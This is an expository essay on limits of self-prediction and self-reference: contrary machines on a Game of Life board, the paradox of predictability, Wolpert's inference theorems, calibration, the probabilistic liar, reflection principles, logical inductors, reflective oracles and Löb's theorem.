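The most serious limit for the reasoner is that the guarantees hold only in the long run. If the row number doubles every day, row one trillion comes up around day 40. We could change a logical inductor's prices on the first thousand days to anything, including 99 cents for a dead cell and one cent for 1 + 1 = 2. Traders could make only a finite profit from those days, so it would still be a logical inductor. The criterion therefore permits any credence on day 40. A reasoner betting on row one trillion today still has to decide how much weight to give the billion cells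 already computed, of which almost exactly half were live.

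## A machine that does the opposite of what is predicted

Some predictions affect the events they are about, unlike a bet on a distant rule 30 cell. A simple machine can falsify every prediction it reads about its own behavior by doing the opposite.

Suppose a machine on a Life board reads a prediction of its next output, 0 or 1, and outputs the other number. A single logic gate can do this. A glider gun sends a glider down the output lane, where a glider stands for 1. If a glider arrives on the input lane, which is a prediction of 1, the two gliders collide and vanish, so the output is 0. If none arrives, which is a prediction of 0, the gun's glider gets through and the output is 1.

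In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes the same device as a box with a red and a green light. Laplace's demon, placed inside the world, has to tell the box which light it will turn on. The demon knows everything relevant, so its prediction should be right, but the box always turns on the light the demon didn't name. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

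### Why no announcement can be right

Let p be the announced prediction and f(p) the machine's output in response. The announcement is correct only if f(p) = p, that is, if p is a fixed point of f. For the contrary machine, f(p) = 1 − p. The only fixed point of this function is 1/2, which the machine can't output. A machine with two possible outputs can respond to predictions in only four ways.

| Machine | Output if told 0 | Output if told 1 | Correct announcements |
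|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | 1 | 0 | None |
| Obedient | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A machine with two possible outputs can follow one of four possible rules for responding to an announced prediction, and only one of them, always doing the opposite, makes a correct announcement impossible. With many possible outputs and a randomly chosen response to each prediction, about 37 per cent of machines have no fixed point, meaning no prediction that would be correct once announced.

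The starting board still determines the contrary machine's output. If the board leads the predictor to announce 0, the output will be 1, and anyone outside the board can work out both by applying the rule. A second predictor on the board can also predict the output correctly if it keeps its result away from the machine. Even the first predictor can have a correct belief about the output, though it can't announce it correctly. It can announce 0 while storing "the output will be 1" in its own memory.

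Greater speed or knowledge doesn't help the predictor, because the machine acts after it has read the announcement. Ismael says such a prediction interferes with the event it is about. This interference is negligible in astronomy but common in social life, where published election forecasts affect who votes. An election forecast can still be correct. For example, if a forecast of x per cent for a candidate leads to a result of 70 − 0.4x per cent, a forecast of 50 per cent comes true. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that some public forecast will be correct whenever the result changes continuously with the forecast. His result doesn't apply to the contrary machine, which has only two outputs and jumps from one to the other.

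Interference can also help a reasoner. If someone asks a machine which word it is about to display, any word it displays is the right answer. Ismael compares decisions to such answers. Other people may find it hard to predict what someone will decide, but the person deciding can't get it wrong, because whatever they settle on is their decision.

### From classical physics to free choice

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that classical physics, like quantum physics, limits what a predictor inside the world can foresee. In 1960 Donald MacKay applied a similar idea to human choice. Suppose a scientist could predict someone's choice from the state of their brain. If the person came to believe the prediction, their brain would change, and the description used to make the prediction would no longer be accurate. MacKay concluded that the person would not be mistaken in refusing to see the choice as inevitable.

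Michael Scriven's 1965 version has no announcement. He supposed that the person who wants to avoid prediction has the same information and ability as the predictor, and can therefore work out the prediction and do something else. Lewis and Richardson replied in 1966 that each side may have enough time to finish its calculation against some opponents, but they can't both have enough time against each other. If two machines on a Life board simulate each other tick by tick, each has to finish after the other, which is impossible. A machine that reads an announcement avoids this problem because it doesn't need to calculate the prediction.

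### Blaming the instructions

The starting board fixes both the announced prediction and the machine's output, but determinism doesn't guarantee that they match. A spectator outside the world doesn't face this problem, because its prediction isn't an event on the board and can't change the output.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, adds that even an outsider fails if it has to announce its prediction by acting on the system. His example is a row of dominoes with a heavy block that fits into either of two slots. In the first slot the block props up the last domino, and in the second it lets the domino fall. The outsider must put the block in the first slot to predict a fall and in the second to predict that the domino will stand. Either move makes the prediction false. The failure depends on whether the announcement affects the outcome, not on whether the predictor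 is inside or outside the world.

Syrakos concludes that the paradox reveals nothing about determinism. Without the word "prediction", the instruction is to put the block in the first slot and have the domino fall, or put it in the second and have it stand. The laws allow neither combination, so knowing more about dominoes would not help anyone carry out the instruction.

He also points out that whether a device is contrary depends on the code used to express the prediction. Anybody can turn an empty square on a sheet of paper into a contrary device by ruling that filling it in means "it will stay empty". And if an incoming glider means 0 and its absence means 1, the glider gate confirms every prediction instead of contradicting it. The gate depends on a code in the same way that an eight-bit adder adds only relative to a reading of its outputs. But a predictor that has to settle on a code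 in advance can still be contradicted, because someone who knows the code can wire the machine to match.

Syrakos imagines a computer that tries anyway, by simulating a sealed room containing the dominoes, the block and itself. The simulation gets stuck when the computer's own arm moves the block, because the arm's movement depends on a result that the simulation hasn't reached. If the computer assumes that the domino will fall and carries on, it finds that the domino will stand. If it starts again from that result, it finds that the domino will fall. The answers alternate for as long as it keeps trying.

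A more cautious computer could announce only what it has proved. The machine would need separate input lanes for the two predictions, so that sending nothing counts as no prediction. Suppose the computer's proofs are sound and it immediately announces any result about the machine's next output. If it proved that the output would be 1, it would announce 1, the output would be 0, and it would have proved a falsehood. The same goes for 0. So it won't prove either result in time, and will make no prediction, even if it has the rule and the complete starting board in memory.

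### Does the fault lie in the information or in the laws?

Ismael's 2019 explanation is that no part of a world can have all the information that fixes the future. In Newton's physics, a complete record of every known body doesn't determine what happens next unless no other bodies exist, and no set of local observations can establish that. In special relativity, influences travel no faster than light, so influences that had not reached the predictor when it made its announcement can reach the machine before it acts.

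In Life, effects spread at most one cell per tick. Suppose the predictor announces its prediction at tick 1,000 and the machine, in almost the same place, acts at tick 1,100. The announcement can depend on a square of the starting board 2,001 cells wide, and the machine's output on a square 2,201 cells wide. The larger square contains 840,400 cells that the smaller one doesn't, and a glider that started among them could wreck the machine.

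This explains why a predictor that relies on observation can't be sure of its forecast. But McCarthy's computer already has a list of the whole starting board, and it still can't announce the output correctly. Dorst makes a similar objection in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. A predictor that can't know the complete state of the world might still guess it, and a correct guess should work as well as knowledge for calculating the future. Dorst adds that in a small world with Life-like laws and clearly marked edges, nothing obvious would stop an inhabitant from exploring the grid and working out its complete state at some past tick.

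Dorst prefers an explanation that Ismael gave in 2016 and later abandoned. It relies on the Humean view that laws of nature summarise events rather than govern them, much as a melody depends on all its notes, including those still to come, and doesn't make the pianist play them. If so, the prediction and the machine's response are among the events that determine the laws. A predictor that fails despite knowing the past state and calculating correctly must have been wrong about the laws, because its own prediction helped to make them different. On the rival view, the laws already exist when the predictor consults them, so Dorst thinks its failure would be a brute fact.

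Dorst accepts that this explanation works only if the future isn't yet real, since otherwise the complete summary would already exist and could be guessed. Many philosophers doubt that this view of time is compatible with relativity.

One of Dorst's cases shows why this explanation isn't needed for a Life board. Avi has made an educated guess about the laws and a past state of the universe. Her colleague Trey plans to calculate what her guess implies a contrary machine will do, and then feed the result to the machine. The machine will do the opposite, so if Trey calculates correctly, Avi's guess must have been wrong. Dorst thinks Avi should lose confidence in her guess as soon as she hears of the plan, even though the guess is about things that are already settled.

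If Avi and Trey live on a Life board, and Avi has correctly guessed its rule and starting state, Trey's plan can't make her guess false. To find out what the rule and starting state imply about the machine, he has to calculate what he will feed into it, and he can't get the correct answer before he feeds it in. He will finish too late, make a mistake, or give up. If Avi had good reason for her guess, she should expect Trey's calculation to fail, and she doesn't need to revise her beliefs about the laws or the past.

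Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, deny that resolving the paradox requires ruling out an all-knowing predictor inside the world. They compare the paradox to the case of someone who claims to predict correctly that you will have eggs for breakfast, and also claims that hearing the prediction will make you choose not to have them. Together, the two claims are incoherent whether or not determinism is true. Dorst replies that we should still prefer an explanation of an impossibility if there is one, as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true.

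I think the missing fixed point explains why every predictor fails, while the details of a particular predictor show how it fails. To learn anything further about laws or time, we would have to look elsewhere.

Dorst also notes a parallel with Turing's proof. If a program could determine which programs eventually stop, someone could write another program that consulted it and did the opposite. Syrakos objects that Turing's problem concerns what happens over unlimited time, whereas the machine's light comes on at a known moment. The two proofs use the same trick but establish different limits. An outside computer can always work out the contrary machine's output, but Turing's limit applies to outside computers too.

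### Questions, answers and facts

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, uses the same trick to prove a limit on observation and memory as well as prediction. He starts with the set U of all possible histories of a world. In the Game of Life, each starting board gives one history u, which includes everything that happens on that board.

A device in the world is a pair of functions on these histories. X(u) is the device's setup in history u, including the question it must answer. Y(u) is its answer, 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". A third function, Γ(u), gives the fact in question, such as whether zero, one or two gliders hit a certain wall. All three depend on the whole history because the device, its question and its answer are parts of the world.

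A device infers Γ if it has a suitable setup for each value that Γ can take. For the gliders, it needs one setup for "Is the number zero?", another for "Is it one?" and a third for "Is it two?" In every history with a given setup, the device must answer "yes" if the number is the one asked about and "no" if it isn't. Inference in Wolpert's sense is therefore an infallible method for answering a particular set of questions.

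No device can infer every fact, because no device can infer its own answer, Y. To do so, it would have to correctly answer the question "Is your answer no?", which means answering "yes" exactly when its answer is "no". That requires Y(u) = −Y(u), which is impossible because Y(u) is either 1 or −1, so no setup can make the device right in even one history.

The proof doesn't depend on the laws of the world or the speed of the device. Wolpert points out that it also applies to a device that answers after the event, and to one that could solve problems no ordinary computer can. It even applies if someone has loaded the correct answer into the device beforehand. But he also proves that for any single fact, some possible pair of functions infers it, so the theorem doesn't show that any fact is unknowable to every device.

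The fact the device gets wrong can also be a later event. The contrary machine outputs the opposite of the device's answer, −Y. Wolpert gives an example that needs no special machine. In it, H is the set of states that the world reaches at some later time if it starts in any state where the device's display shows "yes". The device is asked whether the later state will be outside H. If it answers "yes", the later state is in H by definition, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "no", the world did not start in one of the "yes" states, so the later state should be outside H and this answer should be wrong too.

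That last step can fail in Life, where different boards can lead to the same board. Suppose the display and the device disappear so completely that a "yes" board and a "no" board become identical. The later board then belongs to H after either answer, and "no" was correct. Wolpert's example works in a classical world whose present also fixes its past. In Life, the answer has to leave a trace, and the contrary machine provides one. The theorem is unaffected, because the functions apply to whole histories and the answer remains part of the history after its last trace has gone.

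A device that is allowed to stay silent can also avoid error. If it is asked "Will you fail to say yes?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong answers. If it says nothing, it does fail to say "yes", but it has asserted nothing false. The theorem rules out a device that always answers and is never wrong, but not one that is never wrong and sometimes gives no answer.

### Two machines that infer each other

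Two devices can't always cover each other's gaps by answering questions about each other. Wolpert proved that they can't both infer each other's answers if they are distinguishable, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

The first device is asked, "Will the second answer yes?", and the second is asked, "Will the first answer no?" If each can infer the other's answer, each has a setup that guarantees a correct reply to its question. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some history. There are four possible pairs of answers in that history.

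| First device | Second device | Which is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The second, because the first didn't answer "no" |
| Yes | No | The first, because the second didn't answer "yes" |
| No | Yes | The first, because the second did answer "yes" |
| No | No | The second, because the first did answer "no" |

The first device must match the second, but the second does the opposite of the first, so one of them is wrong in every case. The second device is therefore a contrary machine for the first.

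The theorem permits inference in one direction. One machine can watch another's display and report what it showed, provided the second isn't also answering questions about the first. Two devices can even infer each other if they aren't distinguishable. For instance, their designer could link the controls so that either both have to match or both have to differ, which prevents anyone from setting one to match and the other to differ.

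### Does a correct answer amount to knowledge?

Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) connects these devices with epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. In the standard approach, an agent has a set of histories that it can't rule out, and it knows a claim if the claim is true in all of them.

That definition implies logical omniscience. If someone truthfully tells an agent the product of two enormous primes, the agent knows the factors, since they are the same in every history with that product. Wolpert calls this absurd. The definition also implies that a rock on the moon knows whether it is in sunlight, since its temperature rules out the other possibility.

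Wolpert's remedy is to require that a knower can answer questions, which the rock can't do. An agent may be able to answer correctly that A is true and that A implies B, but have no setup that gives it the answer about B. In his theory, B must then be true, but the agent need not know it. This fits a machine that has stored 8,051 and the rules of arithmetic but hasn't yet looked for factors.

Alex Flint has objected that Wolpert's definition of inference is too weak to capture knowledge, using a camera as an example. By this definition, a camera infers whether a scene is light if it has a switch with two positions, "Is it light?" and "Is it dark?", and a lamp that reliably comes on when the answer is yes. But the camera may do nothing else with the result, and most people would hesitate to say that it knows anything, or that the moon rock would if it had the same switch and lamp.

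The objection seems right about knowledge, but it doesn't weaken the impossibility theorems. If knowing the answers to a set of questions requires at least the ability to answer them correctly, then no device can know, in that sense, what is impossible for any device to infer. A definition of knowledge with more requirements could add to these limits but not remove them.

### Announcing a probability instead

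A predictor that can't safely say "1" might say "1, with probability 0.7". A contrary machine can counter that too. It always outputs 1 if the announced probability of 1 is below 1/2, and 0 if it is 1/2 or higher.

A single output can't show that a probability of 0.7 was wrong, so forecasters look at long records. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts. For example, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days to which it gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. Calibration is a modest aim, because if it rains every second day, someone who always says 50 per cent is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

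David Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated on every possible sequence of events. Philip Dawid replied with a simple construction, which is the contrary machine. The event happens when the forecast is below 1/2 and doesn't happen when it is 1/2 or more. If the forecasts are split into those two groups, at least one group grows without end. In the lower group, the average forecast is at most 1/2 but the event happens every time. In the upper group, the average is at least 1/2 but the event never happens. Either way, the average forecast in the endless group differs from the event's actual frequency by at least 1/2, however long the record becomes.

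Three years earlier, Dawid had proved that a forecaster who obeys the probability axioms and learns each result must have credence one in its own long-run calibration. The two results are consistent because the forecaster gives the whole infinite contrary sequence a probability of zero. It gives each event in that sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first ten events together at most 1 chance in 1,024. The method can still fail, because a single gate next to the forecaster's display is enough to produce the sequence.

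### How a coin helps

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can do better by choosing its forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and the whole record, but it must fix each event before seeing that day's random choice. The forecaster can then make its calibration error arbitrarily small, with a probability that approaches 1 as the record grows, whatever the opponent does.

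One such method uses only the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The forecaster tracks how often the event has happened on the days when it used each forecast. A forecast of 0 can't have been too high, and a forecast of 1 can't have been too low. So either some forecast has been exactly right, and the forecaster uses it again, or there are two neighbouring forecasts, such as 0.5 and 0.6, of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high. In the second case, the forecaster picks one of the two at random, with odds that depend on the sizes of their errors.

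If the event happens, it worsens the record of 0.5 but improves that of 0.6, and if it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. An opponent that doesn't know which forecast came up therefore can't choose an outcome that is sure to worsen the forecaster's record. Over many days the errors shrink to about the spacing between the forecasts, and the forecaster can reduce them further by using more closely spaced forecasts.

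Choosing a forecast at random helps only against a machine whose action is fixed before it sees the forecast. The contrary machine in this section reads the forecast before it acts, so a random forecast is no better than any other. If the forecaster picks 0.5, the event doesn't happen, and if it picks 0.4, the event happens.

### Where the coin comes from

A reasoner on a Life board has no random coin, but it could use a program that turns a short secret pattern, called a seed, into a long irregular string of bits. Rule 30 can do this, with a secret starting row as the seed. An opponent that knows the seed and can calculate fast enough will know each forecast in advance, and Dawid's construction then works as before. But if the seed has 100 cells, an opponent that doesn't know it faces about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possibilities. Unless that opponent finds a shortcut, the reasoner may do as well as it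 would with a random coin.

The forecaster could also get bits from gliders that start in a distant part of the board. The opponent can't have observed a glider if nothing from the glider's starting region could have reached the opponent before it committed to a choice. But the starting board could still match the distant gliders to the opponent's choices in a way that makes the forecaster do badly, whether or not anyone designed it that way.

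Foster and Vohra's guarantee can be restated without chance, by counting strings of random bits. If the opponent's strategy is fixed and uses only past forecasts and events, then for long records the forecaster is well calibrated on all but a small fraction of the possible strings of a given length. A determined board contains just one of these strings, and it may be one of the exceptions, so the method can fail on some starting boards. To be confident of success, the reasoner needs a reason to treat the strings as about equally probable, just as it needed a reason to give equal weight to the arrangements of cells above a distant rule 30 cell.

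A forecaster with no source of randomness can still meet a weaker standard. In 2004 Sham Kakade and Dean Foster showed that a deterministic method can be calibrated on every sequence if a tiny change in a forecast makes only a tiny difference to how the test counts it. Logical inductors depend on a similar restriction, since traders' orders must change continuously with prices.

Suppose the forecaster alternates between 0.499 and 0.501, so the contrary machine outputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The forecaster passes a test that treats the two forecasts as nearly the same, because every forecast was about 0.5 and half the outputs were 1. But anyone who reads the third decimal place can predict every output with certainty.

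## A reasoner with beliefs about its own beliefs

A contrary machine falsifies every prediction it reads. A reasoner can get into the same trouble with no such machine nearby, because the truth of some sentences depends only on how strongly the reasoner believes them. Suppose a computer on a Life board stores this sentence at address 700 of its memory:

"My credence in the sentence at address 700 is below one half."

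The sentence is true if the computer's credence in it is 0.2 and false if its credence is 0.8. Philosophers call this the probabilistic liar, after the ancient liar paradox, "this sentence is not true".

### Why no credence fits

Call the sentence H, and let x be the reasoner's credence in it. Suppose the reasoner is always certain what its own credences are, and that it is coherent, meaning its credences obey the probability axioms.

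H is the statement that the reasoner's credence in H, x, is below 1/2. If x is below 1/2, the reasoner is certain that it is, so it is also certain of H, and x is 1. If x is 1/2 or more, the reasoner is certain of that, so it is certain that H is false, and x is 0. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no value of x is possible.

Again, there is no fixed point. A reasoner with credence x in H is committed to credence f(x), where f(x) is 1 if x is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A stable credence would need f(x) = x, but f only takes the values 0 and 1, and f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0.

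Campbell-Moore (2016) formalizes this proof in *Self-Referential Probability*. The proof depends on four assumptions, and a reasoner could give up any of them.

| Assumption | Cost of giving it up |
|---|---|
| The reasoner can express H | It also loses many harmless claims about its own beliefs |
| It has one exact credence in every sentence | It has no number to use in decisions that depend on H |
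| Its credences obey the probability axioms | It may have different credences in sentences it knows to be equivalent |
| It is certain of its own credences | It can be unsure what it believes |

### Why a ban is difficult

The same problem can arise without an odd sentence like H, so forbidding such sentences would not solve it. Campbell-Moore adapts an example by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in which Alice hopes for a promotion from an insecure boss who will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice can't hide what she feels, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below one half.

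Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that people should not believe they are in such a position. Alice could doubt what she has heard about her boss, and the computer could doubt that address 700 contains H. But one version of H rules out such doubts. If every sentence has a code number, a standard construction called the diagonal lemma produces a sentence, numbered n, that is provably equivalent to "my credence in sentence number n is below one half". The equivalence follows from arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner can't doubt it.

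A ban would also exclude sentences that are usually harmless. "My credence in every sentence on my display is below one half" is normally true or false. If it appears on the display itself, and the reasoner has low credence in everything else there, it becomes another version of H. Kripke pointed out that ordinary claims about truth can also turn paradoxical when the facts are unfavourable, so nobody can identify the paradoxical ones from their wording.

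### Caie's incoherent reasoner

The philosopher Michael Caie argued in 2013 that rationality may require a reasoner to have incoherent credences in H and its negation. He started from a well-known argument for coherence based on how far credences are from the truth. The ideal credence is 1 in a truth and 0 in a falsehood, and a common measure of inaccuracy is the average squared distance from that ideal. For any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate whichever sentences are true.

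Caie objected that this comparison holds the truth of H fixed while the credences change. A change of credence can make H true or false, so he proposed judging credences by how accurate they would be if the reasoner had them.

| Credence in H | Credence in not-H | H is then | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | False | 1/4 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | True | 9/16 |
| 1/2 | 1 | False | 1/8 |

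The last row has the lowest possible error, although its credences add up to 3/2. The usual argument would favour the middle row, because 1/4 and 3/4 are closer to the ideal whether H is true or false. But a reasoner that moved from the last row to the middle one would make H true, and its error would rise from 1/8 to 9/16.

Campbell-Moore replies that Caie's rule has unacceptable results in other self-referential cases, where it requires negative credences, mistakes about one's own credences, or different credences in logically equivalent sentences. Its recommendations also depend on the chosen measure of inaccuracy and can conflict with those of the betting argument.

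H also poses a problem for the betting argument, because a bookmaker who knows only the reasoner's credence can always win. If the credence is 1/2 or more, H is false, and the bookmaker sells the reasoner a worthless ticket for at least 50 cents. If the credence is lower, H is true, and the bookmaker buys a ticket worth $1 from the reasoner for less than 50 cents. Campbell-Moore concludes that the reasoner should not bet at its credences here. She also suggests that it should use its current credences to judge the accuracy of possible ones, instead of treating belief as an action with consequences.

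Caie's recommended state is also hard to maintain. A reasoner in it is certain that H is false, yet has credence 1/2 in H. If it lowered that credence to 0 to match its certainty, H would become true, so it can stay accurate only by not drawing an obvious conclusion.

### Having no exact credence

Campbell-Moore prefers to give up the assumption that a credence is a single exact number. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, she adapts Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. Her version first settles sentences that don't mention credences, then sentences about credences in those, and so on. It never settles H, which gets the whole range from 0 to 1. The reasoner then can't have credence one in "H or not H", even though it is a logical truth.

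Another version in her thesis keeps the reasoner certain of that logical truth by representing the reasoner as a set of coherent credence functions. Suppose the set contains two functions, one giving H credence 0 and the other giving it credence 1. If the reasoner's credence in H were 0, H would be true and the correct credence would be 1. If it were 1, H would be false and the correct credence would be 0. The reasoner therefore has no reason to change the pair, and both functions give "H or not H" credence 1.

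She also revises the assumption of self-knowledge. The reasoner must be certain that its credence in H is at least one half only when that claim is true. Her theory of truth leaves claims about the credence in H unsettled, so the contradiction does not arise.

Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement about the probabilistic liar, H. That may be good advice, but a reasoner that examines itself will find it hard to follow. If it has no credence in H, then its credence in H isn't below one half, so H is false. Once it notices this, it has a credence in H again and the problem returns.

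### Knowing one's credences almost exactly

A smaller change is to make the reasoner's knowledge of its own credences slightly imprecise. Suppose that as its actual credence in H rises from 0.499 to 0.501, its credence that this value is below 1/2 falls steadily from 1 to 0. The jump is now a slope that passes through 1/2 when the actual credence is 1/2, so a credence of 1/2 in H is stable.

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that the imprecision can be smaller than any margin one cares to name. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language can't define its own truth. Their reflection principle covers every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

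if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The inequalities in the condition must be strict. A comment on *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* quotes a version that allows equality. Under that version, a reasoner with credence exactly 0.3 would have to be certain that its credence lay strictly between 0.3 and 0.3, which is impossible.

The principle requires the reasoner's credence in H to be exactly 1/2. If P(H) were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of that and so certain of H, which contradicts a credence below 1/2. If P(H) were above 1/2, it would be certain that H was false, which is also a contradiction. At exactly 1/2, the reasoner is certain that its credence lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer limits on either side of 1/2, but the principle doesn't require it to know whether its credence is below 1/2. The claim that it is below 1/2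 is H itself, so the reasoner gives that claim probability 1/2.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes the same behaviour for a threshold of 30 per cent. Such a reasoner thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its credence is very slightly under 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance that it is very slightly over. It is certain that its credence is over 0.2999.

As a result, the reasoner gives probability 1/2 to its credence being below one half, but probability 0 to its being below by a tenth or more, by a hundredth or more, or by any other fixed margin. This is odd, because any number below one half is below it by some margin. The Gaifman condition, which a reasoner needs in order to become nearly certain of every true universal law, rules this out. But when Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, added a similar condition to a system for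 self-referential credences, the system could prove every instance of some general claim and also prove that the claim was false. They considered this almost as bad as a contradiction.

### What the fixed-point proof provides

Christiano and his co-authors use a fixed-point argument to prove that credences satisfying the reflection principle exist. For any coherent assignment P, they consider the set of coherent assignments that are certain of every true statement placing one of P's values strictly between two rational numbers. This set is never empty, and any mixture of two members is also a member. Given these properties and a continuity requirement, a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own set. This P is therefore right about its own values to within any margin, however small.

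The proof doesn't show how to find P, so it doesn't provide a program that a Life computer could run. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* also acknowledges that nobody had yet shown whether the result helps with a reasoner's trust in its own proofs.

Obeying the principle also differs from believing that one obeys it. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* distinguishes an outer principle, which describes the reasoner from outside, from an inner one, which the reasoner states in its own language. A reasoner can satisfy the outer principle and be certain that its credences are coherent. But such a reasoner must assign probability zero to the claim that it is both coherent and satisfies the inner principle.

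### A price near the threshold

A credence in H can settle near 1/2 through a simple process, without an uncomputable fixed point. Suppose the reasoner repeatedly sets its credence in H to the proportion of earlier rounds in which H was true. Its credence starts at 0, which makes H true, so the next credence is 1. That makes H false, so the next is 1/2. The sequence continues with 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, getting closer to 1/2. Campbell-Moore studies more elaborate processes of this kind, building on work by Leitgeb.

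The prices of a logical inductor, the computable market in sentences, behave similarly. Let Hₙ be the sentence "the price of Hₙ on day n is below 50 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of Hₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. If these prices stayed around 45 cents, every ticket would eventually pay $1, and a trader could make unlimited profits by buying tickets. If they stayed around 55 cents, every ticket would be worthless, and a trader could profit by selling tickets.

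Prices can stay very close to 50 cents without being exploited, because traders' orders must change continuously with the price. However sharply a trader switches from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents, there must be some price in between at which it does neither, and the day's price can be set at or very near that price. Each day's actual price is still on one side of the threshold, so each Hₙ is definitely true or false, and anyone who runs the program and reads enough digits of the price can find out which.

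Like the reasoner in Christiano's proof, a logical inductor knows its own credences only approximately. The price of "Hₙ costs between 49 and 51 cents today" approaches $1, while the price of "Hₙ costs less than 50 cents today" remains near 50 cents. But these prices are computable, and their errors are ordinary small amounts that shrink over time. The theorem doesn't specify how large the errors are on any particular day.

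### An oracle that answers at random

Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than some number p. For programs that always output 0 or 1, the oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

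A program can be designed to contradict the oracle. It queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q is greater than 1/2, the oracle must always answer "yes", so q is 1 and 1 − q is 0.
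- If 1 − q is less than 1/2, it must always answer "no", so q is 0 and 1 − q is 1.
- If 1 − q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer "yes" half the time, which gives q = 1/2 as required.

Only the last case is consistent. The program still does the opposite of what each answer suggests, but this doesn't make the oracle wrong, because the question was about a probability, not a particular output. With a threshold of 0.7, the same calculation gives q = 0.3.

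A fair coin could answer this one question, but no computer program can replace the oracle for every question. If one could, a contrary program could calculate how likely the replacement was to answer "yes" about the contrary program itself, then output 0 if "yes" was at least as likely as "no", and 1 otherwise. The contrary program's output would no longer be random, so the replacement would have to give the right answer every time, but it would give the wrong one at least half the time.

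In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues use reflective oracles to describe idealised AI agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Such an agent can rely on its predictions approaching the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses. This condition is hard to meet when the universe contains other agents that are predicting the first agent's predictions of them. Agents that try to predict every computable universe are not computable themselves, so a list of computable universes leaves out any universe that contains them. With a reflective oracle, the hypotheses can include universes whose inhabitants use the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents can then predict one another consistently. But the oracle is a mathematical ideal that nobody could build on a Game of Life board.

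### What a system can prove about its own proofs

A reasoner may also want to trust its own proofs. Imagine a proof checker whose circuits never fail, and let S be the system of axioms and rules it uses. A program can list the axioms, which include those of ordinary arithmetic. □φ means "S proves φ", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that if a system S of this kind is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is written ¬□⊥.

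Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. If S proves "if S proves φ, then φ is true", then S proves φ itself:

if S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ

Gödel's theorem is the case where φ is a contradiction, because ¬□⊥ means the same as □⊥ → ⊥. If S proved ¬□⊥, then by Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥.

The statement □φ → φ, "if S proves φ, then φ", looks like very modest self-trust, but by Löb's theorem S can prove it only if S can also prove φ. When φ is the true claim "8,053 is prime", S can easily prove the statement because it can prove φ. If S proved the statement for the false claim "8,051 is prime", it would also prove that 8,051 is prime. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if S proves ψ, then φ", which the diagonal lemma supplies for any φ.

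1. Suppose S proves ψ. Then S proves "if S proves ψ, then φ". S can also verify that it has a proof of ψ, so it proves "S proves ψ". Putting these together, it proves φ.
2. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, S also proves □φ → φ. Therefore it proves □ψ → φ.
4. That is what ψ claims, so S proves ψ.
5. S verifies that proof and so proves □ψ. By step 3, it proves φ.

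If a reasoner accepts □φ → φ ("if I can prove φ, then φ is true") for every sentence φ, it can prove anything, including 0 = 1. A stronger system may be able to prove that the reasoner's system S is consistent, but it faces the same limit with its own proofs.

### Giving up some self-knowledge

Standard logics of belief face this obstacle too. They usually assume that a reasoner believes every theorem of the logic and the consequences of its beliefs, and that it never believes a contradiction. They also assume that whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it. This last assumption, positive introspection, plays the same part in Löb's proof as S verifying its own proofs.

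Ahrenbach (2024) shows in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that these assumptions make the reasoner's beliefs inconsistent once self-referential sentences are available. The logic has "I don't believe any contradiction" as a theorem, so the reasoner believes it. This is equivalent to "if I believe a contradiction, then it is true". By Löb's theorem, applied to belief, the reasoner then believes a contradiction.

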